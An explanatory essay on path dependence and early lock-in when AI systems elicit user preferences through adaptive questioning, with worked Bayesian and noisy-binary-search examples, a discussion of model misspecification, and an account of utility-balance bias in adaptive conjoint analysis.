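# Path dependence and early lock-in when AI systems elicit preferences question by question

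## What is adaptive preference elicitation, and what would count as lock-in?

Adaptive preference elicitation is a way of learning what a person wants by asking them questions one at a time and choosing each question based on their earlier answers. A computer program, often a language model, asks the questions and keeps a running estimate of the respondent's preferences. The usual alternative is a fixed questionnaire, in which everyone gets the same questions.

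Suppose a travel assistant first asks a user planning a week in Lisbon about their budget. The user is distracted and types "as cheap as possible", though they would gladly pay more for a quiet room. The assistant then asks whether they would prefer a hostel or a shared flat, whether a night bus is acceptable, and which budget airline to avoid. The user answers honestly and ends up with a list of hostels, because no later question gave them a reason to mention the quiet room. A fixed questionnaire would probably have asked about hotels at some point. But the user might instead turn down the hostel, the flat and the night bus, leading the assistant to ask about budget again. Whether adaptive questioning tends to enlarge or correct such a mistake depends on how the questions and answers affect each other.

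### The elicitation loop

We write θ for the respondent's preferences, x for a question, y for its answer, and h for the history of all questions and answers so far. The questioner starts with a prior, p(θ), which gives a probability for each set of preferences the questioner can represent. The prior often comes from data on other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) learns its prior from complete preference profiles, so the prior already links a taste for detailed explanations with a taste for worked examples.

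The questioner then picks a question, receives an answer and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | h, x, y) = p(θ | h) · p(y | θ, x) / p(y | h, x)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of preferences θ after the answer. On the right, p(θ | h) is the prior, the probability of θ just before the answer, and p(y | θ, x) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with preferences θ would give this answer. The denominator is the probability of the answer averaged over all the preferences that are still possible, and makes the posterior sum to one. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next round.

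Suppose the travel assistant allows for only two kinds of traveller, thrifty and comfort-loving, and considers them equally likely. It assumes that thrifty travellers answer "cheap" nine times in ten and that comfort-loving ones do so twice in ten, through carelessness or misreading. After the answer "cheap", the probability that the traveller is thrifty is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82. If the traveller then gives the opposite answer to an equally reliable question, the probability falls to 0.36. One honest answer is therefore enough to make comfort-loving the more likely type, provided the assistant asks a second question.

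Whether it asks depends on how it scores questions. The usual score is expected information gain, which Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, describe as the dominant criterion in many fields. It rests on entropy, written H, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now, minus the entropy that the questioner expects to be left with after the answer:

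EIG(x) = H(θ | h) − Σ p(y | h, x) · H(θ | h, x, y)

The sum runs over the possible answers, each weighted by its probability. Equivalently, a question's score is the uncertainty about its answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner knew the respondent's preferences. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of 20 Questions in which the player already knows that the mystery person is male and was born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80 bits, because it splits the candidates nearly in half and each candidate has a clear answer. A question on whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores 0.01 bits, because the answer is hard to predict but would be just as hard to predict if the player knew who the person was. "Was this person born in the 19th century?" scores about zero, because earlier answers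 have already settled it.

A questioner that treats an earlier answer as certain therefore assigns no value to a question that would double-check it, even if the answer was a mistake. A more cautious questioner still assigns that question less value than before. At the start, the travel assistant's budget question is worth 0.40 bits. After the careless reply, another budget question of the same reliability is worth only 0.26 bits, so the assistant asks about beach or city instead, where the odds are still even and a question is worth 0.40. The arithmetic would be the same after an honest reply, because nothing in a single answer distinguishes honesty from carelessness.

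The choice is normally greedy. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on computing such designs, explains that a greedy program picks each question as though no others would follow. *GUIDE* (2026), a system that learns how much weight a person gives different considerations, has an optional lookahead that also factors in how informative a follow-up each question would allow.

The loop also needs a stopping rule. Bose and colleagues allow five questions. *VISTA* (2026), a system that infers a user's values from a few survey answers, stops when the value of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the best question's value at the start. This kind of rule uses the system's own probabilities to measure how much doubt remains. If those probabilities have settled on the wrong answer, the system may stop before any answer corrects them.

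### Why the questions adapt, and where

Adaptive elicitation aims to get the same precision from fewer questions. *Simulation-based optimal Bayesian experimental design for nonlinear systems* (2011) gives the intuition that a sequential design should do at least as well as a fixed one, because it can use information that arrives along the way. A questioner that sees the answers could always ignore them and work through a fixed list. This argument holds on average if the questioner plans well and has a correct model of how people answer. Greedy question selection only partly meets the first condition. The second fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that no settings let it represent how the respondent really answers. In simulations by Sloman and colleagues, adaptive sampling biased the estimates when the model was misspecified, and the bias grew with the misspecification.

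Where the conditions hold, adaptation can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Adaptive tests of ability typically need no more than half the items of the full test to be equally reliable. The reduction can be smaller for preferences. In the experiments of Bose and colleagues, five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones. The learned links between preferences mattered more, because without them the predictions stayed close to the population average no matter how many questions the program asked. The respondents were simulated, and the evaluation left out the noisy and inconsistent answers of real people, so it did not measure the risk of adaptation.

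Commercial assistants already ask questions of this sort. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that asks clarifying questions before it assembles a buyer's guide, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Shopping Research tool for personalized product discovery* (2025) lists budget among the things it asks about. For film recommendations, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, trained a model to ask questions from broad to narrow, starting with genre and moving on to sub-genres or favourite directors. This order is sensible for a conversation, but it means that the answers most later questions depend on come first, before the questioner has anything to check them against.

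Other systems learn from comparisons. *GUIDE* can ask which of two considerations, a or b, matters more to a person and update their weights, w(a) and w(b), using the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives the probability that the person prefers a to b as w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, also learns a reward from comparisons, but Bose and colleagues note that it fits the pooled preferences of many people and doesn't try to discover an individual user's preferences by asking questions. Some designs mix fixed and adaptive questions, as in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which a version of the Claude model asked 80,508 people a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each person's answers.

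*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of language models as questioners, a method it called generative active task elicitation. GPT-4, then a leading model, questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the condition, it invented cases for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. The person and the model then separately judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the person's answers. The experiments, including baselines, involved 388 participants. Questioning did better than having users write a paragraph about their preferences in six of ten comparisons of final accuracy, and in seven of ten when speed also counted.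 Participants generally found it no more demanding than writing the paragraph. The system had no explicit prior or posterior, and GPT-4 used only the transcript to choose questions and make predictions.

### Slips, anchors and lock-in

Early answers can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. A slip is an answer that does not reflect the respondent's preference and does not affect later answers. For example, one of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted a .edu address. An anchor is an early number, option or answer that pulls the respondent's later answers towards it. If the same participant had rejected .edu addresses to stay consistent with the rule they had just written, the rule would have been an anchor. Later answers provide evidence against a slip, but they tend to agree with an anchor and so appear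 to confirm it.

Either can produce path dependence, a term from the social sciences. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) traces the concept to the idea that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. In elicitation, path dependence means that the same starting preferences can lead to different final estimates, depending on the early answers or the order of questions.

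How much this matters depends on whether the effect lasts. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, illustrates this with urns that start with one maroon ball and one brown. In the Polya process, each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is maroon, the chance of maroon on the next draw rises to two thirds. The urn can settle at any mixture, and early draws influence which one. In the balancing process, each ball goes back with one of the opposite colour. A maroon first draw cuts the chance of another to one third, and the mixture drifts back to half and half whatever happened at the start.

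Lock-in is path dependence that remains when the available questions have run out. (Economists use the term differently, for a choice that has become the best one only because everyone else has made it.) The definition includes the limit on questions because people have little patience for answering them. A travel assistant that needs fifty questions to recover from a careless answer, but can ask only five, is locked in.

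Amplification is a stronger claim, that an early wrong answer leaves a larger final error under adaptive questioning than it would in a fixed questionnaire of the same length. The comparison is needed because a wrong answer somewhat distorts any estimate based on the answers, so a shift in the final estimate is not evidence against adaptive questioning in particular. The lengths have to match because additional questions reduce the effect of a wrong answer under either method.

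Suppose that, after a slip on the first question, ten fixed questions leave an estimate 12 points off on a 100-point scale and ten adaptive questions leave it 10 points off. There is no amplification, even if the errors without the slip would have been 8 points for the fixed method and 4 for the adaptive one, so that the slip added six points to the adaptive error and only four to the fixed one. An experiment that reported only the adaptive errors, 4 points without the slip and 10 with it, would make adaptation look harmful even though it still gave the better estimate. Many studies use randomly drawn questions instead of a fixed list, which serves much the same purpose because the answers don't influence which questions come next.

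### How an early answer can persist

One possibility is that the estimate gives the early answer too much weight. Bayes' rule doesn't do this by itself, because the posterior for a given set of questions and answers multiplies the prior by one likelihood for each answer, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. But the likelihoods can be wrong. If the travel assistant assumed that comfort-loving travellers never say "cheap", a single careless use of the word would put their probability at zero, and no later answer could raise it. Less extreme versions occur in practice. The program of Choudhury and colleagues discards any candidate that makes a recorded answer too improbable, so one wrong answer can eliminate the true candidate, depending on where the cut-off is set. They also found that language models become overconfident too early when they update only by having the conversation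 in their context. And if the prior links preferences to one another, a mistake about one preference shifts the estimates of others that the questioner never asks about.

An early answer can also affect which questions come next. In an example from Bose and colleagues, two simulated users rate on a five-point scale whether they want a conversational tone. The program asks the user who answers 5 about humour and real-world examples, and the user who answers 1 about formal definitions, structured format and comprehensive coverage. Across the study's four test domains, different answers to the same question led to a different next question 39 to 62 per cent of the time.

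But suppose the 1 was a slip by someone who likes casual explanations. The program would not ask about humour straight away, but each of its questions about formality would give this person a chance to object. Steering is harmful when later questions take the early answer for granted. "Hostel or shared flat?" assumes a small budget, whereas "Would you pay more for a quiet room?" tests that assumption. Some supposedly adaptive questioners do not respond to answers. On mathematics problems, a rival program that Bose and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning ended up asking every user the same questions, so a slip could not have changed what it asked. Sloman and colleagues point out that in Bayesian linear regression with a fixed noise level, the best next question does not depend on the earlier answers.

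Finally, an early question or answer may change what the respondent says later. Many of the people in Anthropic's interviews began by talking about productivity, then spoke of their lives outside work when asked what they hoped productivity would bring them. The follow-up may have uncovered a deeper preference or prompted one that the person would not otherwise have voiced, and the transcript would be the same in either case. Better probabilities offer only limited help with this problem, because the questioning has changed the answers they are based on.

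Li and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind by comparing how often people said yes to each test case after a conversation with GPT-4 and after writing a paragraph on their own. They saw no shift. This is some evidence against a push in one common direction, but it reveals little about a pull towards each person's own first answer, since pulls in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. Detecting those pulls takes an experiment that varies the opening question at random and compares what people say afterwards.

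## Does an early wrong answer fade as more questions are asked?

An early slip fades if the questioner allows for slips, has enough questions left, and gets a fresh answer when it asks something again. A small example shows why each condition matters. The most someone would pay for a hotel room lies in one of eight equal price bands, numbered 1 to 8. The true band is 7, but the questioner starts by treating all eight as equally likely. It asks questions of the form "is it above x?", where "above 4" means somewhere in bands 5 to 8. It always picks the question for which it considers yes and no closest to equally likely. If slips are equally likely on every question, this is also the question with the highest expected information gain.

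### One slip among eight cells

The first question is "above 4?", which splits the cells evenly, and the respondent wrongly says no. Suppose the questioner assumes that people never make mistakes. It rules out cells 5 to 8 and asks "above 2?", and a correct yes leaves cells 3 and 4. It then asks "above 3?", and another correct yes leaves only cell 4. The questioner is now certain of a cell three below the true one, partly because of two correct answers. It expects to learn nothing from further questions. If it asked "above 4?" again anyway and the respondent said yes, Bayes' rule would require it to divide by zero.

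*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a more general form of this elimination. Each question splits the remaining possibilities as evenly as it can, and each answer removes those that disagree with it. If every answer is correct, the method needs close to the fewest possible questions under fairly mild conditions, but a wrong answer permanently removes the correct possibility.

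A questioner that allows for slips never rules out a cell. The standard update gives each cell a weight. After every answer, it multiplies the weight by 1 − p if the cell fits the answer and by p if it doesn't, where p is the slip rate. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) uses this update as the core of its methods. At a slip rate of 10%, the factors are 0.9 and 0.1. Only their ratio matters, so the table below uses 9 and 1. A cell's probability is its weight divided by the total of all eight weights.

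| Question and answer | Cells 1 and 2, each | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Probability above 4 | Probability of cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Above 4? No (slip) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Above 2? Yes | 9 | 81 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Above 3? Yes | 9 | 81 | 729 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 28.1% | 7.0% |
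| Above 4? Yes | 9 | 81 | 729 | 729 | 729 | 729 | 729 | 77.9% | 19.5% |
| Above 5? Yes | 9 | 81 | 729 | 729 | 6,561 | 6,561 | 6,561 | 96.1% | 30.9% |
| Above 6? Yes | 9 | 81 | 729 | 729 | 6,561 | 59,049 | 59,049 | 99.3% | 46.8% |
| Above 7? No | 81 | 729 | 6,561 | 6,561 | 59,049 | 531,441 | 59,049 | 98.9% | 80.1% |

Honest answers to other questions gradually raise the probability of the upper half, cells 5 to 8, again. A yes to "above 2?" counts in favour of cells 3 to 8, and a yes to "above 3?" counts in favour of cells 4 to 8 and against cell 3. The probability that the limit is above 4 therefore rises from 10% to 17% and then to 28%, although the questioner has not asked about it again.

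At that point, "above 4?" is again the question closest to 50/50. The probability of a limit above 5 is 21%, and of one above 3 it is 91%. Asking "above 4?" again is expected to yield 0.44 bits of information, against 0.37 for "above 5?" and 0.19 for "above 3?". The questioner returns to its first question because most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the limit is above 4; it has no special routine for checking its work.

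A true answer this time puts 78% (2,916/3,744) of the probability above 4. After three more honest answers, cell 7 has 80% (531,441/663,552), the neighbouring cells 6 and 8 have 9% each, and cell 4 is down to 1%. If the respondent had answered the first question correctly, the questioner would have asked "above 4?", "above 6?", "above 7?" and then "above 6?" again. Cell 7 would have had 88% (6,561/7,488) after those four answers, so the early wrong answer added about three questions.

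Now suppose the respondent says no again when the questioner returns to "above 4?". The weights become 81 each for cells 1 and 2, 729 for cell 3, 6,561 for cell 4 and 81 for each cell above it. Cell 4 now has 6,561/7,776, or 84%, of the probability, and the probability above 4 has dropped to 4%. It drops this far because the questioner treats the two answers as independent, and two independent slips on the same question would happen only 1% of the time. If the second "no" only repeats the first, it adds no information, and the probability above 4 should have stayed at 28%.

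Further questions make this worse if the respondent gets "above 4?" wrong every time. The questioner then asks "above 3?", "above 4?" and "above 3?", and after seven answers it puts 99.3% on cell 4 and 0.1% on cell 7. It would keep alternating between these two questions. An honest answer to "above 5?" or "above 6?" would count against cell 4, but the questioner never asks either because it rates the answers as too predictable.

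To test whether adaptation amplifies the error, we compare it with a fixed questionnaire of the same length. An evenly spaced list of three questions is "above 2?", "above 4?" and "above 6?". A list of seven can include every question from "above 1?" to "above 7?" once. The next table shows the probability each method assigns to the true cell, using the same 10% slip rate for the update.

| Questions and answers | Adaptive | Fixed |
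|---|---|---|
| Three questions, all answered honestly | 72.3% | 44.5% |
| Three questions, "above 4?" answered wrongly | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| Seven questions, all answered honestly | 99.5% | 80.9% |
| Seven questions, first answer to "above 4?" wrong | 80.1% | 73.6% |
| Seven questions, every answer to "above 4?" wrong | 0.1% | 73.6% |

With three questions, the slip leaves the adaptive questioner further from the truth than the fixed list, which is amplification, and also lock-in if the conversation ends there. With seven questions, the adaptive questioner loses 19 percentage points to a single slip and the fixed list loses only 7, but the adaptive questioner still ends up ahead, so there is no amplification. If the respondent repeats the wrong answer, the fixed list ends up ahead instead, because it asks that question once and the adaptive questioner asks it three times.

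Adapting may still be worthwhile in a short conversation. If the respondent answers "above 4?" wrongly one time in ten and answers the other questions honestly, the adaptive questioner's average probability on the true cell after three questions is 66%, compared with 42% for the fixed list. The adaptive questioner does better on average but worse when the respondent makes that mistake. This trade-off might be acceptable for a shopping assistant but might not be when recording a patient's treatment preferences.

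### What holds in general when the model is right

The example is a small case of noisy binary search, which means finding a target with yes-or-no questions whose answers are sometimes wrong. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes an early version by Horstein, in which a sender tries to convey a number over an unreliable line. At each step, the sender transmits whether the number is above or below the median of the receiver's posterior. This is the same even-odds rule. Jedynak and colleagues later showed that this rule minimises the entropy of the posterior. Waeber and colleagues showed that the expected distance between the estimate and the target shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

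We can also say roughly how many questions it takes. For n cells and a slip rate of p, Dereniowski and colleagues give a method that finds the right cell with any chosen probability of success. The main part of the number of questions is

log₂(n) / I(p), where I(p) = 1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the other terms grow more slowly as n increases. I(p) is the most information that one answer can provide. At a slip rate of 10% it is 0.53 bits, compared with one bit for an answer that is always right. Slips therefore nearly double the length of a long search. For a million cells, the main term rises from 20 questions to about 38. If half of all answers were wrong, I(p) would be zero and no number of questions would help.

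No way of choosing questions can avoid these extra questions. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that any method with an error probability of at most δ needs, on average, at least about (1 − δ) log₂(n) / I(p) questions when n is large. Such a method also needs additional comparisons between the target and its immediate neighbours, and more of them when the required confidence is higher. The example fits this pattern, since most of the doubt left after seven questions is about cells 6 and 8.

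In a proof for a related search problem, Dereniowski and colleagues compare the weight of the true target with a benchmark that halves after each question. With a 10% error rate, a correct answer raises the target's weight relative to the benchmark by 1 + log₂(0.9), or 0.85 bits. A wrong answer lowers it by 2.32 bits, which cancels the progress from nearly three correct answers. The average gain per question is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits, which is I(p) again.

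In this account, a wrong answer does the same harm on the first question as on the tenth. If the number of questions is fixed, an early wrong answer is less dangerous because more honest answers follow it. The worry about early answers in particular must therefore have another source, such as a respondent who sticks to them or a model that gives them too much weight.

However, independent errors in the answers do not make the whole record behave like independent data. Dereniowski and colleagues found that an earlier analysis of noisy binary search had wrongly treated the answers to all questions within a certain range as independent. Earlier answers had helped to determine which questions fell within that range. Anyone who analyses one part of an adaptive interview separately can make the same mistake.

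Preferences are usually more complicated than a position on a line, and the more general result that applies to them is Bayesian consistency. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) explains that a posterior is consistent if it closes in on the true value as observations accumulate. Most of the theory assumed that the observations were alike or followed a sequence set in advance, so it doesn't cover adaptive questioning. Kujala (2015), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proved consistency for questioners that choose each question by its expected information gain. The result also holds when the chosen question isn't the best available, as long as its expected gain is always at least some fixed fraction of the best one's.

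The theorem requires that, given the person's true preferences, their answers are independent of one another and follow the probabilities the model assigns. Very similar preferences must lead to very similar probabilities for every answer. For any two different preferences, at least one available question must distinguish them. The range of possible preferences must also be bounded, or behave mathematically as if it were. Under these conditions, the posterior converges to the true preferences with probability one, for almost any true preferences that the prior allows. A prior that favors the wrong preferences can slow this convergence but can't prevent it.

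The reasoning behind the theorem also explains why an early error can't last. A finite set of alternatives limits how much there is to learn, so the information gained from each question must eventually shrink towards zero. If the posterior still gave substantial weight to two distinguishable preferences, some question would remain informative, and the questioner would have to ask that one or another nearly as good. The uncertainty between them must therefore disappear. The posterior can't keep converging on the wrong preference either, because a correct model's probabilities are calibrated. Among all the respondents for whom it puts 84% on cell 4, the limit is in cell 4 for 84%.

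According to Kujala, most questions in a long run refine the leading estimate. The number used to rule out distant rival explanations grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the total, so a questioner with a correct model never stops checking them but does so less and less often. An unlucky series of answers can still make a rival temporarily more probable.

Giving up adaptation to avoid these risks can require many more questions. In one of Kujala's examples, the questioner looks for the intensity at which a person detects a stimulus, on a scale from 0 to 100. Answers are uncertain only within a few points of the threshold, so questions further away provide almost no information. In the long run, a fixed design that spreads questions evenly over the scale needs at least 25 times as many questions to match the accuracy of the best adaptive design. Doubling the range roughly doubles that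 figure.

These results concern long runs, and a conversation may end after five questions. They also require the questioner to keep asking about everything it needs to know. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016), which deals with finding the best of several options by repeated measurement, proves that the posterior for an option closes in on its true quality if measurements of that option continue without end. It also proves that if they stop, the posterior neither settles on a value nor completely rules any out. In the Lisbon example, twenty more questions about hostels wouldn't correct a mistaken estimate of how much the traveller cares about quiet, unless the answers also carried information about quiet.

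The questioner also has to assume a slip rate and probably won't know the true one. Nowak replaces elimination with a gradual update like the one in the table and allows the assumed and true rates to differ. The probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially if the true rate is below one half, the assumed rate is above the true one, and a repeated question gets an independent answer each time. The available questions must also let the questioner move between hypotheses in small steps, as they do in binary search. If these conditions fail, the questioner may ask unsuitable questions and even end on a wrong hypothesis.

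With a true slip rate of 10%, Nowak's formula guarantees the fastest decline in error when the questioner assumes 25%. The formula gives only a minimum rate of progress, so 25% may not be the best assumption in practice. In the eight-cell example, a questioner that assumes 25% multiplies weights by 3 and 1 instead of 9 and 1. It reconsiders the wrong answer sooner after the same slip, asking "above 3?" and then returning to "above 4?" as its third question instead of its fourth. But it also takes longer to settle on the right answer. After seven answers with no other slips, it has put only 64% on cell 7, compared with 80% for the questioner that assumes 10%.

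A constant slip rate is a simplification. Someone whose limit is just above the top of cell 6 may hesitate over "above 6?" and have no trouble with "above 1?". *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, 2016) studies a version of the even-odds rule that allows the slip rate to vary between questions. It repeats the question at each point until a statistical test settles the direction, and the number of repeats grows without limit as the search approaches the target. The questioner's probabilities are no longer a true posterior, so the earlier proof of exponential convergence does not apply. The method still converges, but more slowly in terms of the total number of questions.

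Independent answers to repeated questions may be the hardest of these conditions to meet with people, who can remember what they said and may repeat or defend it. The theorems do not rule out lock-in for someone who does this unless the model represents that behaviour.

### When the questioner has the wrong model

The respondent who keeps giving the same wrong answer defeats a model that assumes independent slips. A model can also be wrong about the preferences themselves, even when every answer is honest. Sloman and colleagues simulated this with choices about money. They generated 200 gambles, each offering some probability p of winning an amount G and otherwise a loss of L, and a simulated person could take the gamble or decline it. The questioner assumed a simple form of expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

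pG^α − (1 − p)L^α

and α, which controls how quickly value grows with the amount of money, is the only thing to learn. The more valuable the gamble, the more likely the person is to accept it.

In the main test, the simulated people instead followed prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's description of how people make risky choices. They distorted the probabilities and gave losses more weight than gains. One example is a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $10 and a 40% chance of losing $10. The expected-utility formula gives this gamble a positive value for any α, so the questioner always predicts that people will accept it more often than not. Someone who counts losses double, but otherwise takes the dollar amounts and probabilities at face value, values it at 6 − 8 = −2. Under the simulations' choice rule, this person declines 88% of the time, which no value of α can explain.

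Sloman and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each and measured how well the questioner predicted choices on all 200 gambles. When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, adaptive and random questions eventually led to equally good predictions, but adaptive questions reached them sooner. When they followed prospect theory, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. This is called active learning bias, which means that a model trained on adaptively chosen questions predicts worse than the best version of the same model could, even after a great many answers.

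A simpler case, adapted from an illustration in the same paper, shows how this happens. Suppose a person's rating of a product is the square of some quality x, which runs from 0 to 10, but the questioner assumes the rating is βx and tries to learn β. Under that assumption, the most informative question is always about a product with x = 10, where a small change in β changes the rating most. The questioner keeps asking about such products, receives ratings of about 100, and settles on β = 10. It then predicts a rating of 50 for a product with x = 5, when the true rating is 25. Questions spread evenly over the range would lead to β = 7.5. The average squared error over the whole range is 333 with β = 10 and 125 with β = 7.5.

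Nobody made a mistake in this example. The questioner was in effect using a fixed questionnaire with badly chosen questions, because it would have asked about x = 10 whatever the person said. Earlier answers also did not influence the questions in the linear regressions of Sloman and colleagues, so the harm they found there is not path dependence.

In the gambling simulations, earlier answers affected which question came next, so path dependence was possible. But the researchers measured average error and did not insert a wrong answer at the start or give the same simulated person different opening questions. The result is good evidence that adaptive questions can do worse than random ones when the model is wrong, but not that early mistakes grow.

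Sloman and colleagues reduced the harm by assuming that people's answers were noisier than they really were. In the linear regressions, raising the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000 eliminated the disadvantage of adaptive questions. The improvement was nearly the same when they kept the questions chosen under the lower noise assumption, so it came almost entirely from reading less into each answer rather than from asking different questions. In the gambling simulations, assuming that choices were only a tenth as sensitive to value as they really were also reduced the bias. With this approach, however, the same number of answers supports only weaker conclusions.

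A later paper, which Sloman also co-wrote, asks which questions remain useful when the model is wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the final prediction error into three parts. Let f* be the true answer to a question, f̄ the prediction of the best version of the questioner's model, and f̂ the prediction that the questioner has actually learned. Averaging over the questions on which the predictions will be used, which we write as E, gives

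E[(f̂ − f*)²] = E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The first part, misspecification bias, comes from the model's inability to represent the truth, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second, which the paper calls estimation bias, is the distance between what the questioner learned and the best its model could do. The third depends on whether these two errors point in the same direction. If they do, they add up and amplify the total error. If they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. (This use of "amplify" concerns the model's two errors, and an early wrong answer need not be involved.)

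In the rating example, the best prediction is 7.5x and the learned one is 10x. The first part of the error is 125, the second is 208 and the third is zero, for a total of 333. The third part always averages out to zero in ordinary linear regression of this kind, so earlier analyses of the linear case didn't need it. But it can matter at particular points. At x = 5, the best prediction is 12.5 too high and the learned one is another 12.5 above that, so the errors add up. At x = 10, the best prediction is 25 too low and the learned one is 25 above it, so they cancel. In nonlinear models, these effects need not average out.

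De-amplifying data come from questions whose answers pull the estimate in the opposite direction to the model's error. In the example, a question at x = 5 would do this. The questioner predicts 50, hears 25 and lowers β, which reduces an error that the model's bias was making worse. Another question at x = 10 would change nothing, because the prediction there is already correct. The term is slightly confusing because the errors are called de-amplifying when they have opposite signs, but new data are useful where the errors have the same sign.

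Tang and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing questions, which multiplies three scores. The first is the expected information gain. The second is higher for questions that make the set asked so far more like the questions on which the predictions will be used. The third is higher for questions that are likely to be de-amplifying. This third score can't be calculated exactly, because it depends on the best version of the questioner's model, which is unknown. Tang and colleagues therefore train a second predictor to fit the answers so far while making different predictions from the current estimate, and they give a higher score to questions on which the two predictions differ strongly.

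The researchers tested the rule with deliberately wrong models on three problems: fitting a straight line to a curve, locating two sources of sound, and working out how a drug moves through the body from a few blood samples. With suitable settings, the rule led to better predictions on all three than random selection, information gain alone, or a version without the de-amplification score. On the sound and drug problems, it did so even though it chose the least representative questions of any method, which suggests that representativeness was not the only thing that mattered.

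However, the rule's performance depended on its settings, including how much weight it gives to representativeness. With a low weight, the rule did worse than random selection on the drug problem and on a harder version of the curve problem. With a high weight, it did worse than random on the sound problem but best of all on the drug problem. Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose the settings, and in practice a questioner has no true answers to check them against. The rule's advantage over random selection also shrank as the model became more wrong. None of the tests involved preferences or a deliberately wrong first answer, so it is not known whether the rule would help someone whose first answer was a slip.

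## Have adaptive consumer surveys distorted the preferences they measured?

Adaptive consumer surveys have probably distorted the preferences they measured, usually by modest amounts, and part of the distortion came from how researchers analysed the answers. The evidence comes from conjoint analysis, a market research method that infers how much people value each feature of a product from their comparisons of whole products. For example, someone might compare a $70 laptop bag without a handle with a $100 bag that has one. After enough comparisons, a statistical model can estimate a weight, called a partworth, for the price and for each feature, such as the handle or logo. Comparing a feature's weight with the weight of price shows how much the person would pay for the feature.

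Adaptive conjoint analysis first asks people to rate how important each feature is, then shows them pairs of products and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other. For each new pair, the program picks two products that it currently estimates to be nearly equal in value, a rule called utility balance. Close comparisons are meant to make people think harder and to reveal more than obvious ones. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argued that the rule biases the feature weights. By then companies had used the method for more than 25 years, and in 2001 it accounted for 37% of Sawtooth Software's sales.

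### How an error in one answer steers the next question

Hauser and Toubia's simplest model has two product features. Suppose a handle is worth 30 points to everyone and a pocket is worth 20. The first question compares a bag with only the handle to one with only the pocket. The accurate answer is that the handle is better by 10 points, but suppose half the respondents answer 20 points too high and half answer 20 points too low. Their answers are 30 or −10, which still average 10.

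The second question measures one feature by itself, for example by comparing a bag with a pocket to a bag without one. The program picks the feature that looks less valuable, because that comparison is closer to balanced. For simplicity, we assume that everyone answers this question accurately. The program works out the other feature's weight from the two answers.

| First answer | Feature in the second question | Estimate for the handle | Estimate for the pocket |
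|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (too high) | Pocket | 50 | 20 |
| −10 (too low) | Handle | 30 | 40 |
| Average of the estimates | | 40 | 30 |
| True weight | | 30 | 20 |

Each error overstates one feature's value without understating any other's. The average estimates for the handle and the pocket are both 10 points too high, a third of the handle's true weight but half of the pocket's.

Hauser and Toubia prove that the same pattern holds more generally in the two-feature model. Let w₁ be the larger weight, w₂ the smaller one and ε the error in the first answer. If ε is below w₂ − w₁, the program asks about feature 1 next and overestimates feature 2 by −ε on average. Otherwise it asks about feature 2 and overestimates feature 1 by ε on average. Because ε averages zero, the upward bias is the same number of points for both features, which makes it proportionally larger for the less valuable one.

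A program that always asked about the pocket second would estimate the handle at 50 for half the respondents and at 10 for the rest, which averages to the correct 30. Each person's estimate for the handle would still be off by 20 points, as large an error as the adaptive program makes on one feature or the other. In this example, adaptation shifts everyone's errors in the same direction without making them larger, so averaging over many respondents no longer removes them.

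This is a case of endogeneity, meaning that the choice of questions depends on random errors in the earlier answers. For longer surveys, Hauser and Toubia attribute the bias to the winner's curse. When bidders at an auction each estimate the value of the same object, the winner has probably overestimated it and so pays too much. Similarly, a program that searches for the pair with the smallest estimated difference tends to find one whose difference it has underestimated. The answer then shows a larger difference than the program expected, so the program raises the weights of the features on the preferred side and lowers those on the other. If the preferred side has more features, the total weight rises.

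### What the simulations found

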